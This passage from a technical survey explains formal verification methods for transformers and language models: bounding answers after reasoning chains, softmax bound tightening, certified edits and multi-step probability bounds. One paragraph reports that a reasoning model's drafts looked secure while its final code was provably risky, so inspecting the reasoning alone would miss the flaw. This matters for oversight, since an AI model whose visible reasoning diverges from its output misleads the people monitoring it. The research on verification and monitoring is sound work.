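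A similar combination handles models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is too long for a tree, so Suresh and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts and used BEAVER to bound the answer that followed each chain. For a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 164 chains contained a code draft that passed the security check, but in 80 of these the final answer was still provably risky. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had stopped just before the insecure line, so reading the reasoning wouldn't have revealed the problem.

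### Bound propagation through transformers

BEAVER runs the network on one exact text at a time. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes an approach that can prove properties of every input in a region, such as all small changes to a sentence's word vectors. It propagates linear bounds through a transformer, as can also be done with a recurrent network.

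Attention is the hardest part of a transformer to bound. It combines information from different tokens by multiplying two vectors to get a score for each pair of tokens, turning the scores into weights with a softmax, and using the weights to average a third set of vectors. When the input can vary, both the scores and the average involve products of two uncertain quantities, as in the gates of an LSTM, and the softmax makes each weight depend on all of a token's scores.

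*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) tightens the bounds on the softmax step. Suppose attention averages the values 0, 0.5 and 1, and each value's score can be anything from 0 to 1. Bounding the weights separately puts each one between 0.16 and 0.58. If the weights could vary independently within that range, the average could be as high as $0.5 \times 0.58 + 1 \times 0.58$, or about 0.86. But the weights must sum to one, so raising one lowers the others. The true maximum is 0.68, which occurs when the value 1 has a score of 1 and the other two values have scores of 0.

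Raising a score increases the average only if its value is above the current average. The average is therefore largest when the scores for the largest values are at their upper limits and the rest are at their lower limits. With $n$ tokens, finding this maximum requires sorting the values and checking about $n$ cutoffs, instead of all $2^n$ combinations of limits. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that this gives the tightest sound bound available from the score ranges alone. A tighter bound would have to account for the scores and values depending on the same input.

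*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) applies linear bounds to networks edited to remove or keep a particular skill. On a toy ReLU network, the bounds matched the exact answer. An exact solver for linear arithmetic can't handle the exponentials and divisions in a standard transformer, so for transformers the paper can only show that the true limit lies between each certified radius and the smallest change that an attack found.

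These methods are still far from handling the models that BEAVER can. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested theirs on transformers that classify images of at most 32 by 32 pixels from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Suresh and colleagues expect that propagating bounds through large language models would either take too much computation or give bounds too loose to be useful.

Generating text adds another difficulty, because the bounds have to hold over many steps. In principle, bounds on the next-token probabilities for a whole set of prompts could supply the intervals of an interval Markov model. But if the probability of avoiding a violation were bounded between 0.99 and 0.9999 at every step, the probability of no violation would lie between 0.72 and 0.997 over 32 tokens, and between 0.00004 and 0.90 over 1,000 tokens.
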